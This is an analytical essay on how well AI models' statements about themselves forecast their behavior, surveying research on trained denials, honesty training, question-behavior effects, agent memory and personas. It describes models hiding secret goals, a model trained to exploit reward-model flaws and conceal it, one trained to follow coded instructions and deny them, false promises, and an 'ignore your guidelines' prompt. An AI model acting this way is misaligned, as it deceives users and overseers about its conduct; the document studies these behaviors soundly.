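People's accounts of their reasons can be as generic as a model's. In Nisbett and Wilson's job-applicant study, outsiders' guesses matched the participants' own accounts. People also flatter themselves about as much as models do. In Epley and Dunning's work, students rated their own chance of buying a daffodil 27 points above their peers', and expected to give away a share of their payment 12 points larger than others would. The 15-point shift in models falls between the two. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but these results don't suggest that readers should allow for much more self-flattery in a model than in a person.

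The likelier difference between people and models is in how much their self-predictions reveal about the individual, once flattery is set aside. People's self-predictions, though biased, still helped Epley and Dunning tell more generous people from less generous ones. In Blandfort and Pawar's *Strangers to Themselves*, a model's answers matched other models' behavior almost as well as its own. The two results are not strictly comparable, since Epley and Dunning compared people, while Blandfort and Pawar mostly compared situations faced by one model. No one seems to have given people the same test, pairing each question about themselves with one about people in general.

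The general theory may also be more accurate for people than for models. Someone who reasons "most people would be tempted, so I would be too" is relying on human nature, which changes slowly. A model learns about AI assistants from text that mostly describes earlier systems, and its developers may have trained it to behave differently from those systems.

Human base rates therefore probably understate how unreliable a model's self-report is as evidence about that particular model. How much this matters depends on what the listener already knows. The engineer in the first section raised her estimate from 60% to 75% when her coding assistant said it would admit failure. But she had based the 60% on earlier systems, so if the answer only described how such systems usually behave, she counted the same evidence twice and should have stayed at 60%. Someone who had never used an AI assistant could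 still have learned from the answer.

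## What does training a model to talk about itself do to the value of its reports?

When a model's answers about itself describe AI assistants in general, much of that description comes from its developer. During post-training, developers shape how an assistant talks about itself by writing example dialogues and rewarding certain replies. In preference optimization, a common way of rewarding replies, annotators compare two replies to the same message and training makes the preferred kind more probable. Some developers also write principles, which can cover self-description, and have a model judge replies against them. For example, Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models asks them to express uncertainty about whether they are conscious rather than assert or deny it, as Šekrst notes in *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026).

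When a model is trained to talk about itself, people or other models judge the text it produces. An annotator who reads "I always tell users when I make a mistake" can judge whether the sentence is clear and suitably modest, but usually can't see whether the model told users about its mistakes in other conversations. The training therefore rewards the sentence whether or not it is true. A developer could check the claim against records of the model's behavior, but that takes separate work.

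### Where stock denials come from

Šekrst traced how training leads a model to issue denials that begin "As an AI language model, I do not". Most of these denials concern consciousness and feelings, which nobody can check, but a developer can train a model to make statements about its conduct in the same way.

She used two families of small models whose developers have published versions saved during training. Pythia learned from the Pile, a collection of text that predates the spread of chat assistants. OLMo 2 learned from newer text that includes chatbot transcripts, and its developers also released the model after each of three post-training stages. Šekrst put the same set of questions and unfinished sentences to 66 versions saved during pretraining and to the three later ones. She also counted phrases in the training text. (For OLMo 2's pretraining she searched a closely related collection,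 Dolma.)

| Occurrences per billion tokens | The Pile | Dolma | Example dialogues | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The first phrase is nearly ten thousand times as common in the example dialogues as in Dolma. The preference data include replies that annotators rejected, so the last column shows only that the phrases were common there.

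OLMo 2 learned to deny having feelings after pretraining, although Šekrst had expected it to pick up the denial from web text. She gave each version of the model the words "As an AI language model, I don't have" and compared the probabilities of six possible next words. After four trillion tokens of pretraining, "feelings" had a probability of 0.1% and "access" had 96%, which is roughly how people complete "I don't have" on the internet. After about 0.65 billion tokens of example dialogues, each had about 25%. On direct questions, most of them about inner life, preference optimization then raised denials from 44% to 61% and lowered affirmative answers from 25% to 12%.

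The finished model's answers depended heavily on wording. When asked whether it was conscious, it said no 23 times out of 25. When Šekrst demanded a one-word answer without hedging, it said no 15 times. When she told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said yes 19 times. The same instruction had produced only 3 yeses after the example-dialogue stage of training, so the later stages made the model deny consciousness more often when simply asked and affirm it more often when told to ignore its guidelines.

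The chat format, which uses markers to show whose turn it is to speak, had an even larger effect. When a question began by asserting that the model had no inner life, the model denied having one in 92% of its answers with the markers and 49% without them. The figure for the model before any post-training was 54%. Plain text is unusual input for a chat model, which may account for some of the drop. Still, if the format changes a report but not the model's conduct, the report cannot be accurate in both formats. Šekrst did not test whether conduct changes too.

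These models have between 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Current assistants are far larger, go through much more post-training, and may answer more consistently. Šekrst says her data support no conclusions about them.

### Reference and causation

Šekrst uses these results to argue that a self-report must meet two conditions before it counts as evidence for what it reports. One of them, the reference condition, requires "I" to refer to the system producing the report. OLMo 2 failed this condition before post-training. In 74% of the passages where it called itself an AI, Šekrst had asked it to continue a story about a chatbot, so "I" referred to a character.

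The causation condition requires that the reported state helped produce the report. Someone who says it is raining usually says so because it is raining, but a recording of that sentence is no evidence about today's weather. Šekrst finds only that the trained reports have not been shown to meet this condition. They might still meet it, because training can fully explain the wording of a sentence while some internal state also contributes to it.

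The two conditions apply equally to denials and affirmations. Šekrst points out that the many people who dismiss a model's claim to be conscious because it learned the words in training must dismiss a trained denial for the same reason. The argument also applies to statements about conduct. If a developer trained a model to say "I may sometimes mislead you" because it sounds humble, that sentence is no better evidence than a trained "I would never mislead you".

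However, a self-report can forecast behavior without meeting Šekrst's standard. A bus timetable predicts arrivals because the company that prints it also tells drivers to keep to it. Similarly, a self-report that fails the causation condition can be accurate without being grounded if the developer trains the model to behave as the report describes.

### How common are the denials?

DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, measured how often 115 models from more than 25 providers denied having preferences or experiences, using about 40 conversations per model. Each model invented a writing prompt purely for its own enjoyment, responded to it, and then described and rated what the activity had been like. Models denied having preferences in 11% of the conversations and denied having experiences at the end in 18%.

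Flat denial is far from universal, since 84 of the models denied in at most a quarter of their conversations at both points. Rates varied widely by developer. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models denied in 82–95% of conversations at both points, while Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never did. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 went from 5% at the first point to 85% at the last. Such large differences between companies suggest that the denials mostly reflect what each company trained for. The exact rates are less certain, because other models assigned the labels and the final questionnaire opened with a summary of research on introspection meant to encourage candor.

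DeTure also claims that a model trained to deny its own preferences "cannot be trusted to self-report accurately on anything else". The study did not test this. DeTure acknowledges that its measurements show the reports' coherence, not their accuracy, and it scored no other kind of self-report. Support for the claim comes from experiments in which training on one narrow kind of bad conduct, such as writing insecure code, made models behave badly elsewhere. Training a model to give stock denials may or may not have similarly broad effects. DeTure suggests comparing models' denial rates with the accuracy of their explanations, which would be a reasonable first test.

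### When almost every model gives the reassuring answer

Even if the damage doesn't spread, a trained statement can lose its value as a forecast of the behavior it describes. Suppose a company is choosing a coding assistant and asks each one whether it would hide a failed test. In this invented example, 70% of the assistants that would not hide it at first say "I would not", and so do 35% of those that would. The likelihood ratio is 2, about the same as for people.

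The developers then train their assistants to say "I would not", without checking how the assistants behave. The training changes nine tenths of the other answers to "I would not", so 97% of the assistants that would not hide a failed test now say this, as do 93.5% of those that would. The ratio between these rates falls to 1.04. If the company was 80% confident that an assistant would not hide a failed test, hearing "I would not" raises its confidence to only about 81%. Someone who applied the human ratio of 2 would overestimate the report's reliability, put the figure at 89%, and think the risk had fallen from 20% to 11% when it had barely changed.

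More generally, let *a* be the share of well-behaved assistants that gave the reassuring answer before the training, *b* the share of the others that did, and *t* the share of remaining answers that the training converts. The likelihood ratio of the reassuring answer becomes

$$\frac{a+t(1-a)}{b+t(1-b)}$$

which approaches 1 as *t* approaches 1. For any other answer, the ratio is

$$\frac{(1-t)(1-a)}{(1-t)(1-b)}=\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

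After the training, an assistant's admission that it might hide a failed test is as strong a piece of evidence as before, because the effect of the training cancels out of the likelihood ratio. The ratio is still 0.46, which lowers the company's estimate from 80% to 65%. But such admissions become rarer, falling from 37 in every hundred candidates to about 4.

Real training is unlikely to affect both groups so evenly. The few remaining admissions may also come from accidents of wording, like the one-word format that changed OLMo 2's answers, in which case they would be uninformative too. But the ratio of about 1 is realistic, because both the flat denials of tool misuse in *Strangers to Themselves* and GPT-4.1's denials in the next experiment had it.

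### Training a model to report accurately

Developers can also reward true self-reports. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. The assistant gave a wrong answer in half of them. In every conversation, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the assistant replied correctly, admitting any error.

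The researchers tested the model on long tasks unrelated to school facts. In one, it booked travel for a group of visitors, with secret instructions to use only American Airlines even though the flights cost far more. In another, it tutored a user and also had to send them a suspicious link. The instructions told it to keep the second objective confidential. After each task, the researchers asked whether it had hidden goals.

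Before the training, GPT-4.1 denied having hidden goals whether or not it had them. Afterward, it nearly always admitted to them when they existed and almost never when they did not. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden goals it admitted with the share of its admissions that were true, rose from 0 to .98. With false admissions at 0–1%, this implies that a denial's likelihood ratio rose from 1 to roughly 30, far above the 2 or 3 for people's intentions. The model also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its goals, depending on the task. The training did not change how often it pursued those goals.

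The admissions carried over to new situations mainly when they concerned the model's own answers and matched its own information about them; rewarding true statements was not enough. This carryover largely disappeared when the researchers placed the wrong answers in the conversation and trained the model only to admit them, not to produce them. It also largely disappeared with hard questions that the model consistently got wrong, when training rewarded admissions that matched the correct answer instead of the one the model believed.

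Another result from Li and colleagues lends some support to DeTure's concern. When they trained the model to give wrong answers and left out the follow-up question, its accuracy in judging its own answers fell from 99% to 72% (guessing would give 50%). Training in false statements can evidently damage reports about those statements, but this does not show that a stock denial damages other reports.

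The ratio of 30 should also be discounted somewhat. The hidden goals were in the model's instructions, and knowing a written instruction is easier than knowing one's own tendencies. Knowing the goals is also only part of forecasting behavior, since the model achieved them in 45–100% of attempts, depending on the task. Finally, the training made the model less obedient. In a separate test, it followed its operator's instructions over a user's conflicting ones 61% of the time, down from 72%. Some of the confessions may therefore have occurred because the model was less likely to obey the order to keep quiet.

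In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and other Anthropic researchers (2025) assembled five situations in which Claude models say false things, though other evidence suggests they have the information to recognize them as false. The tests included a goal that was in the weights instead of the instructions. The researchers trained the models on unrelated examples in which an assistant admits that its instructions are deceptive or that it has just lied. The average rate of honest answers rose from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. Training on ordinary code or web text had a much smaller effect, so the models were not just forgetting how to lie.

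The researchers made the least progress with the trained-in goal. Earlier training had taught that model to exploit flaws in the system that scores its replies, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong, and to hide this. With honesty training, the model scored 36% on their measure, compared with 10% with prompting alone. They are unsure how much information the model has about its goal, so it may not have enough to do better. This case is the closest to ordinary forecasting, because people mostly want to know about tendencies that training left in a model's weights.

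Other studies find that the benefits carry over unevenly. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a change to a prompt would alter the models' behavior. When they trained the same models to explain their behavior in their own words, the results were weaker and mixed. One possible reason is that experiments had established the correct predictions, while the explanations used for training were plausible but might be partly wrong. Karvonen and colleagues also cite a method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points on questions with a planted hint but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

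*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) is more encouraging. It describes a method for getting self-reports from models that had learned a broad bad habit from a narrow set of examples, such as giving false information in general after training on obvious lies. The models gave no correct reports without the method, but some reports obtained with it named the general habit, which was not evident from the training examples alone.

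### Training conduct and description together

A trained statement may also be true because the developer trained the behavior it describes too. Developers who want an assistant to say that it admits mistakes presumably want it to admit them, and they can reward both. Sometimes a model can describe its trained behavior accurately without being trained to describe it. According to Li and colleagues, Betley and others found that models trained to write insecure code could state that their code was insecure. DeTure cites a study by Vaugrante and colleagues in which models that had become broadly harmful rated themselves as more harmful, then changed their ratings again after corrective training. The result was similar for the invented preferences in Atkinson's experiment, although the accurate reports came later than the choices.

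But training can also make a model's description of its conduct contradict what it does. For another of their five situations, Wang and colleagues trained a Claude model to obey instructions written in a simple code and to deny knowing of any such instructions, and it learned to do both. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model to describe its conduct can change that conduct, so a developer has to measure the conduct again afterward.

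A true statement may give the listener no new information. Suppose six developers out of ten train their assistants both to report failed tests and to say that they do. If just one of the other four trains its assistant to say this but not to do it, "I would tell you" has a likelihood ratio of 4, and hearing it raises the probability that the assistant reports failed tests from 60% to 86%. If all four do this, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 60%, although the statement is true of the first six assistants. The statement's value therefore depends on how many developers train the words without the behavior. Training the words is probably much easier, since a modest number of sample conversations can do it, while reliable behavior on long jobs is hard to train and measure. A developer's records of how often its assistant reported failed tests would be more useful than anything the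 assistant says.

### Aren't people taught what to say about themselves too?

People also learn to describe themselves and are rewarded for doing it well. Parents praise children for saying they are sorry, and job applicants learn to call themselves reliable. Šekrst accepts that human talk about feelings is entirely learned, but argues that it still counts as evidence because researchers have shown separately that it depends on people's states. For example, reports of a sensation change in an orderly way with the strength of the stimulus. She notes that her standard excludes some human reports, including the invented reasons that Nisbett and Wilson collected.

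The human base rates already include the effects of social training on people's forecasts, so what matters is how a model's training differs. People learn what counts as a good answer from parents, friends, employers and rivals who want different things, so they end up describing themselves differently. A correlation such as .47 depends on that variation. A single company decides what counts as a good answer for every copy of a model, and it has a commercial reason to prefer reassuring answers. If its competitors train their models to give the same answers, those answers no longer distinguish one model from another.

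Training is also more direct for models than for children. Praise is one of many influences on a child, while an annotator's choice leads to changes in the weights that produced the reply. In OLMo 2, a relatively small set of dialogues taught the model to use a phrase that it had not learned to use from four trillion tokens of other text.

The most important difference is probably whether anyone checks self-reports against behavior. A man who promises to help a friend move and then stays home will hear about it from that friend. Such checks don't always happen, and most of the Cornell students who wrongly predicted that they would buy a daffodil probably never had to explain themselves. But over a lifetime, people often face others who remember both what they said and what they did. An annotator comparing two model replies usually sees only the words. The training in *Spilling the Beans*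 adds the check on a small scale, since each conversation contains something the assistant did, a question about it, and a reward for an answer that matches what it did. Developers could do the same for longer and more important kinds of behavior.

Until a developer shows that it has done so, the human figures probably understate how unreliable an assistant's reassuring answers are, at least on subjects companies care about, such as honesty and harm. There is less reason to expect this distortion on subjects where no answer is especially flattering, which may partly explain why models in Contreras's data described their verbosity more accurately than their caution.

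## What difference does it make that a model does not remember what it said?

People who say on Monday that they will finish a job by Thursday usually remember saying so when Thursday comes. Most want to keep their word, and somebody may ask about the job. This makes the statement more likely to come true, even if the speaker had little insight into their own habits on Monday. A language model without an added memory system may answer a question in one conversation and face the situation in another, where the text it reads doesn't include its earlier answer. If people's forecasts are accurate partly because of memory, the human base rates understate how unreliable a model's forecasts are. The size of the difference depends on how much memory contributes to people's accuracy and whether anything in a model has the same effect.

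### "I will" as a commitment

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), the philosopher Richard Moran distinguishes two ways of answering a question about one's own future. Suppose a colleague asks a woman whether she will come to a meeting. She could predict her attendance from the evidence, such as having gone to eight of the last ten meetings. Or she could consider whether the meeting is worth attending and make up her mind, in which case her "I will" expresses a decision. Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. Given his history, the gambler will probably play again. But if he starts to treat his resolution as just more evidence about what he will do, he has begun to give it up.

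Victoria McGeer argued in 1996 that much of people's authority about their own minds comes from their ability to live up to what they say. A man who calls himself punctual commits himself to being on time, and other people hold him to it. His description may then be accurate because he later acted to match it.

On this view, a sincere "I will" is a good forecast only if the decision still has some influence when the time comes to act. Theorists of artificial agents reached a similar conclusion long before chatbots. *Proactive AI* (2026) recounts that Bratman and colleagues described plans as partial commitments that limit later reasoning, so that an agent does not have to decide everything afresh. Cohen and Levesque worked out when an agent may drop a goal because its beliefs have changed. If a plan disappears when a conversation ends, it cannot limit the agent's later reasoning.

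A promise also presupposes that the speaker can keep it, and models often make promises they cannot keep. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on 293 requests, such as to remind the user about the rent tomorrow or to remember a shellfish allergy for next time. Without tools or information about their own setup, four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters promised something impossible, or claimed to have already done it, in 45.9% of their replies. GPT-6.1 Sol, a far more capable model, did so in 4.4% of replies, although it judged those replies itself. The open models' failures fell by nearly half when the instructions stated that the model remembers no past conversations and runs only when the user writes.

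These rates are weak evidence of how often users receive such promises, because the researchers wrote more than half of the requests themselves after finding almost none in public chat logs. The promises are also easy to discount, since anyone who knows how the software works can tell that they won't be kept.

Most forecasts do not require the model to remember making them. "I would tell you if I couldn't get the program to work" can be true of a model that has no record of saying it. Memory could at most make such forecasts somewhat more accurate.

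### How much does being asked change what people do?

Psychologists have measured one part of this contribution by comparing the behavior of people who were asked about an act with that of people who weren't. They call the difference the question-behavior effect. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) describes a study in which asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14% to 26%. The effect is also called "self-erasing errors of prediction", because an overoptimistic forecast becomes less wrong once the speaker has made it.

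Across 116 tests, Wood and colleagues found that asking people whether they intended or expected to do something increased the behavior by an average of 0.24 standard deviations. If half of the people would have acted without being asked, an effect of this size means about 60% would act after being asked. The effect was larger for acts that were easy or socially desirable, and for students.

Other reviews found smaller effects. Wilding, Conner and colleagues, in *Can answering questions change health behaviours?*, put the effect at 0.14 across 96 studies. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, combined 43 randomized trials with about 104,000 participants and got 0.06, enough to raise the share of people who do something from 50% to a little over 52%. They also found signs of publication bias, with journals more likely to publish positive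 results. In the trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, the effect was −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. The best evidence therefore suggests that the effect is very small, although those trials covered only a few behaviors, such as cancer screening, organ donation and drinking, and asking may still affect others.

Asking people about a behavior can change it, but their memory of the answer may not be the cause. Wood and colleagues found little support for any of the leading explanations, including the one closest to McGeer's account, that people act as they predicted to avoid the discomfort of falling short of their own standards. A questionnaire about exercise might also just bring exercise to mind.

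Suppose, as a rough calculation, that half of all people say they will act and half of all people do act. The human correlation of .47 then means that 73.5% of those who said yes act, against 26.5% of those who said no. If being asked pushed each group two percentage points toward its own answer, the correlation without that push would have been .43. If the push was ten points, in line with Wood's larger estimate, the correlation would have been .27. These figures are only illustrations, because the trials measure the average effect on everyone, which could hide opposite effects on the two groups. Still, the estimate of Miles and colleagues implies that most of the .47 does not come from being asked.

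A promise to a friend presumably binds people more than a questionnaire answer does. But researchers mostly used questionnaires to collect the data behind the .47 correlation, so it reflects little of that stronger commitment. A model's lack of memory would therefore be a strong reason to expect less from its promise than from a friend's, but only a modest reason to think that the published human correlations overestimate how well models' self-reports predict their behavior.

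### One conversation or two

Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether a model's self-reports forecast its behavior better when the model can still read them. They gave 11 models from eight developers, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, four tasks much like those in Han's study. The tasks were 52 moral dilemmas to test sycophancy, 30 factual questions with confidence ratings to test honesty, the card game, and a word-association test of implicit bias.

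Before the task, each model rated 13 statements about a way of doing it, which the researchers called a policy. For the dilemmas, the policy was either to judge independently or to defer to the user when uncertain. The statements covered the parts of Ajzen's theory, including the model's intention to follow the policy. Each model answered about both policies, in separate runs, under 27 combinations of instructions, randomness and random seed. The researchers then correlated how strongly the model endorsed a policy with how closely its behavior matched that policy. Neither the questionnaire nor the task included an instruction to be consistent.

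When the task followed the questionnaire in the same conversation, the average correlation between answers and behavior across sycophancy, honesty and the card game was .40, close to the human figures for intentions. A Big Five questionnaire in the same position predicted almost nothing, with correlations of at most .07 on those tasks. Only 3 of its 88 correlations were statistically significant, and two of those were in the wrong direction. Specific questions therefore predicted these models' behavior much better than broad ones, as they do in people.

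In the other arrangement, the model did the task in a new conversation with the same settings but without its earlier answers. The first two columns of the table show how well self-reports forecast behavior in each arrangement. The last two show how well the reports in one arrangement matched the reports in the other, and how well the behavior matched.

| Task | Forecast, same conversation | Forecast, separate conversations | Match between reports | Match between behavior |
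|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .59 | −.02 |
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .81 | .45 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 | .23 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .52 | .98 |

For sycophancy, the forecasts became useless. The likelihood ratio fell from 2.8 to about 0.9, by the rough conversion in the first section. The models described themselves in much the same way in both arrangements, but their behavior in one was unrelated to their behavior in the other.

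The comparison with people should use the second column. When psychologists measure whether people act on their intentions, the act often comes days or weeks after the questionnaire. The test is easier for a model that acts a moment later with its answers still in its context, so matching the human correlation under those conditions is less impressive.

### What the questionnaire did to the models

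In a new conversation, with no questionnaire before the task, the models gave in to the user on 55% of the dilemmas on average. They gave in on 0% after answering questions about independent judgment, and on 43% after answering questions about deferring to the user.

A change from 55% to 0% is a much larger question-behavior effect than the one found in people, which ranges from nothing to about ten percentage points. But the human effect can last, and Wood and colleagues cite one study that detected it a year later. The models' effect lasted only while the questionnaire was in their context.

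Not all of the effect came from models acting on a stated intention. Models were slightly less deferential even after questions about deferring than after no questions. After a Big Five questionnaire, which does not mention users or dilemmas, they gave in on 17% of the dilemmas. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that answering questions about oneself adds material about traits and values to the text, which then influences what the model writes next. An unrelated text of the same length might have some of the same effect, which would be worth checking. Questionnaires also affected the card game. Models turned over 8.9 cards per round without a questionnaire, 8.1 after questions about avoiding losses, 13.2 after the Big Five, and 18.9 after questions about seeking gains.

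These levels also explain how the sycophancy correlation could vanish while the self-reports stayed the same. Suppose a model rates its intention to judge independently at 6 out of 7 and its intention to defer at 4, and behaves like the average model above. In one conversation, its behavior fits the independent policy 100% of the time and the deferring policy 43% of the time, so the stronger intention goes with the better fit. In a new conversation, it gives in on 55% of dilemmas whatever it said before. The researchers appear to have scored that behavior against both policies. It fits the independent policy 45% of the time and the deferring policy 55% of the time, so the stronger intention now goes with the slightly worse fit. Averaging over models that differ in how often they give in produces a correlation near zero.

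The example also shows that the .47 correlation mostly reflects a difference between two policies, one of which the models both endorsed more and followed more closely. When Kocielnik and colleagues compared matched pairs of runs, a larger difference in intention between the two policies did not go with a larger difference in how often the model gave in (−.02). The two differences were correlated only in the card game (.46). These correlations hardly help someone choosing between two assistants to tell whether the one that claims to be more independent really is.

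### Priming and lasting causes

Kocielnik and colleagues describe two reasons a model's statement and its behavior can agree. One is *priming*, in which the text of the statement, or of the question that prompted it, affects what the model writes next. The other is a common cause, such as a tendency that training left in the weights. If a model writes that it will be careful and then turns over few cards, either could explain the match. Removing the statement from the text separates the two explanations, because it removes the priming while leaving the weights unchanged.

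If a model's behavior matches its self-report only because giving the report primed it, the self-report won't be a reliable forecast of what the model does in a new conversation. An engineer might ask her coding assistant on Monday whether it would report a failed test, then start it on a long job in a new conversation on Tuesday. Any agreement that depended on priming would not carry over to the job. She could restore it by copying Monday's answer into Tuesday's instructions, but the answer would then work as an instruction, which she could have written without asking the assistant. Similarly, a safety test that asks a model about sycophancy and then measures it in the same conversation could make the model look much less sycophantic than its users will find it.

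When the researchers pooled the tasks, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation across conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5's correlation fell from .75 to .65, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from .38 to .66. Qwen3 235B's fell the most, from .72 to −.14.

The correlation between statements and behavior seems to have fallen least for honesty, from .67 to .53, when the conversations were separated, but three models account for most of that result. Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B had correlations between .86 and .97 in separate conversations, while seven of the other eight were at .15 or below. Qwen3 235B's statements still matched its behavior very closely on honesty but no longer did overall, so a model's record on one kind of behavior is a poor predictor of its record on another. The honesty result is also less certain because a model can follow both of the policies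 being compared, keeping its confidence accurate and keeping it stable.

Implicit bias is the clearest case of behavior determined by a model's weights. The models' performance on the word-association test was almost identical in the two arrangements (.98), and its correlation with self-report was negative in both. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people who try hard to suppress a bias and show it anyway. A simpler reading is that the models endorsed unbiased answers but gave stereotyped ones regardless of what they had endorsed, which alone would produce a negative correlation under this scoring. In the matched pairs, the negative relationship disappeared (.16). Either way, the behavior was very stable and the self-reports were wrong, so a model can have a lasting tendency and still report it inaccurately.

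To give the models a stable identity, the researchers also tried replacing the 27 settings with 30 short character descriptions, such as a retired businessman or a youth pastor. The models' self-reports became more consistent. The correlation between conversations rose from .53 to .67 for intentions and from .01 to .61 for the Big Five trait of openness. But the link between self-report and behavior did not return in any model that had lost it, and it weakened in the two models that had kept it. The link moved only from −.07 to .09 for sycophancy, and it fell from .53 to .38 for honesty.

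This rules out one explanation for the earlier result, that settings such as randomness were too weak to make the model "the same" in both conversations. The characters made the reports the same, but the behavior still did not follow them. However, the 11 models are no longer the newest, and all four tasks were short exchanges, so models doing long jobs with tools could behave differently.

### Stability without recollection

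A person who says on Monday what she will do on Thursday needs to remember it, partly because by then she may be tired, short of money, or persuaded by someone else. A model's weights stay the same unless the developer replaces them, so it can behave the same way twice without any record of the first time.

*Memory as Asset* (2026) claims that agents without persistent memory "cannot develop consistent preferences". This is true if it means they cannot acquire preferences from experience after training. But the donation preferences in Slama's study carried over to separate conversations, as did the invented preferences that Atkinson's models kept in their weights. A model without memory can be consistent across conversations when its weights determine its behavior, but not when the surrounding text does. Sycophancy may be an especially bad case, because it means being swayed by what somebody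 else has just written.

A model without memory also has no past conduct to defend. Wood and colleagues describe a study in which people who had predicted their own behavior later reported more good deeds in their own past and fewer in other people's. They apparently adjusted their history to fit their flattering forecasts. A model in a new conversation has no earlier forecast to protect and no broken promises to explain away.

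A model that does not remember what it said has nothing to rationalize, which is probably a small advantage on balance. This has not made models candid, because training alone can produce flattering self-reports. A model without memory also lacks the evidence of past behavior that people can use when they forecast. For example, it has no record of how often it gave in to users last month.

People also forget their intentions, sometimes within seconds. The human figures already include these failures, which is another reason not to assume that the figures depend heavily on people remembering what they said.

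### Agents that keep notes

Many developers now add memory to their agents, usually with software that saves pieces of text and inserts some of them into what the model reads later. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of these systems, gives long-term consistency as the main reason developers first built them. An agent tends to choose steps that make sense individually but stray from the overall goal, and a saved statement of the goal is meant to prevent this.

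A saved self-report might work like the questionnaire in Kocielnik's first arrangement, since in both cases the model reads its own words before acting. If so, notes would give an agent some of what memory gives people. But the questionnaire came immediately before the task. To use a note three weeks later, an agent has to save it, find it among many others, and follow it, and any of these steps can fail.

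The first step, saving the information or scheduling the reminder, often fails. Tang and colleagues gave some of their chatbots a tool for saving memories or one for scheduling reminders. Every model, including GPT-6.1 Sol, still sometimes promised to remember or remind without using the tool. The last step, acting on what was saved, can fail too. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has a user's pollen allergy in its memory but ignores it when planning a spring outing.

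In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing whether a remembered history helps an agent do what it said it would do. They gave three open models a file describing a compliance-minded office assistant, and notes on three occasions when it had refused to cut corners. In one, it had declined a manager's request to skip a verification step. Each model first stated how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. It then faced a workplace decision in one of 12 regulated fields, often with pressure to break the rules, and received a follow-up message disputing its choice. In other runs, the models received the rules of the job but not the file or the notes.

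All three models pledged to comply, nearly always in the strongest terms, so the pledges did not help predict which models or runs would break the rules (the likelihood ratio was about 1). In a few percent of runs, a model chose a forbidden option while its pledge was still in the conversation. The file and notes greatly improved compliance in one model and made a negligible difference in the other two.

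The study cannot show what the notes did on their own, because the models always received them together with the character description. The notes were also invented, and no model had actually refused the manager's request. The experiment therefore tested the effect of reading about good conduct, while an agent's real record might also include bad conduct. Even so, some models acted on the notes and others mostly did not, which suggests that a note is weaker than a human memory of having promised.

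Memory files raise another problem that people do not have, because an operator can replace the model and keep the files. Kang and colleagues found that this changed compliance significantly for some pairs of models but not others. Because the new model reads the same notes, it may repeat the old one's promises word for word but behave differently under pressure.

If an agent's saved file contains a description of its character ("I always report failed tests"), the results with Kocielnik's 30 characters suggest that the agent will describe itself more consistently without behaving more consistently. A log of what it did, including any failed tests it didn't report, would give it evidence for a forecast. The log would be at least as useful to the person asking, since an outside model made the better forecasts from such records in *Strangers to Themselves*.

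## Which character is speaking, and does its report hold for the others?

An operator can replace the model that reads an agent's notes, but it is even easier to keep the model and change its character. The same weights can produce a helpful assistant, a villain or the diary of a tired nurse, depending on the preceding text. The assistant's report that it would never threaten anyone may therefore be accurate for the assistant but not for the villain.

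The character can also change without anyone asking for it. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* gives the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a brief period sometimes called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic comments. Anything Grok had said about its values while acting as an ordinary assistant would have predicted those replies poorly.

### Who is answering?

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as a player of roles. They compare it to an improviser, because it does not settle on one character in advance. It keeps a whole range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and narrows the range as the conversation goes on. If *c* stands for a character, the chance that the model does something is an average over all of them, weighted by how well each one fits the text:

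$$P(\text{act} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_c P(c \mid \text{text}) \times P(\text{act} \mid c)$$

On this account, a self-report is useful because it shows which characters are likely. But after three polite messages, many characters, including some that would hide a failed test, could say "I would report a failed test", and later text can change how likely each character is.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, also think that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters. In their view, post-training selects and refines one of these, which they call the Assistant, and talking to a chatbot is then like talking to that character in a story the model is writing. If they are right, the Assistant's reports should forecast behavior well as long as the Assistant is the one acting. The accuracy of those forecasts also depends on how clearly the character is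 defined. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist argued in 2025 that developers never defined the Assistant coherently, and that the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training text.

Others suspect that something beneath the characters has preferences of its own. They call it the shoggoth, after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, and draw it holding up a friendly mask. According to the LessWrong post *Why do we assume there is a "real" shoggoth behind the LLM?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, has said that "the actual shoggoth has a motivation Z". If he is right, this would be the worst case for self-reports. Every character could describe itself sincerely, and all the descriptions could still fail as forecasts in the same way, because none would be about whatever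 determines the model's behavior.

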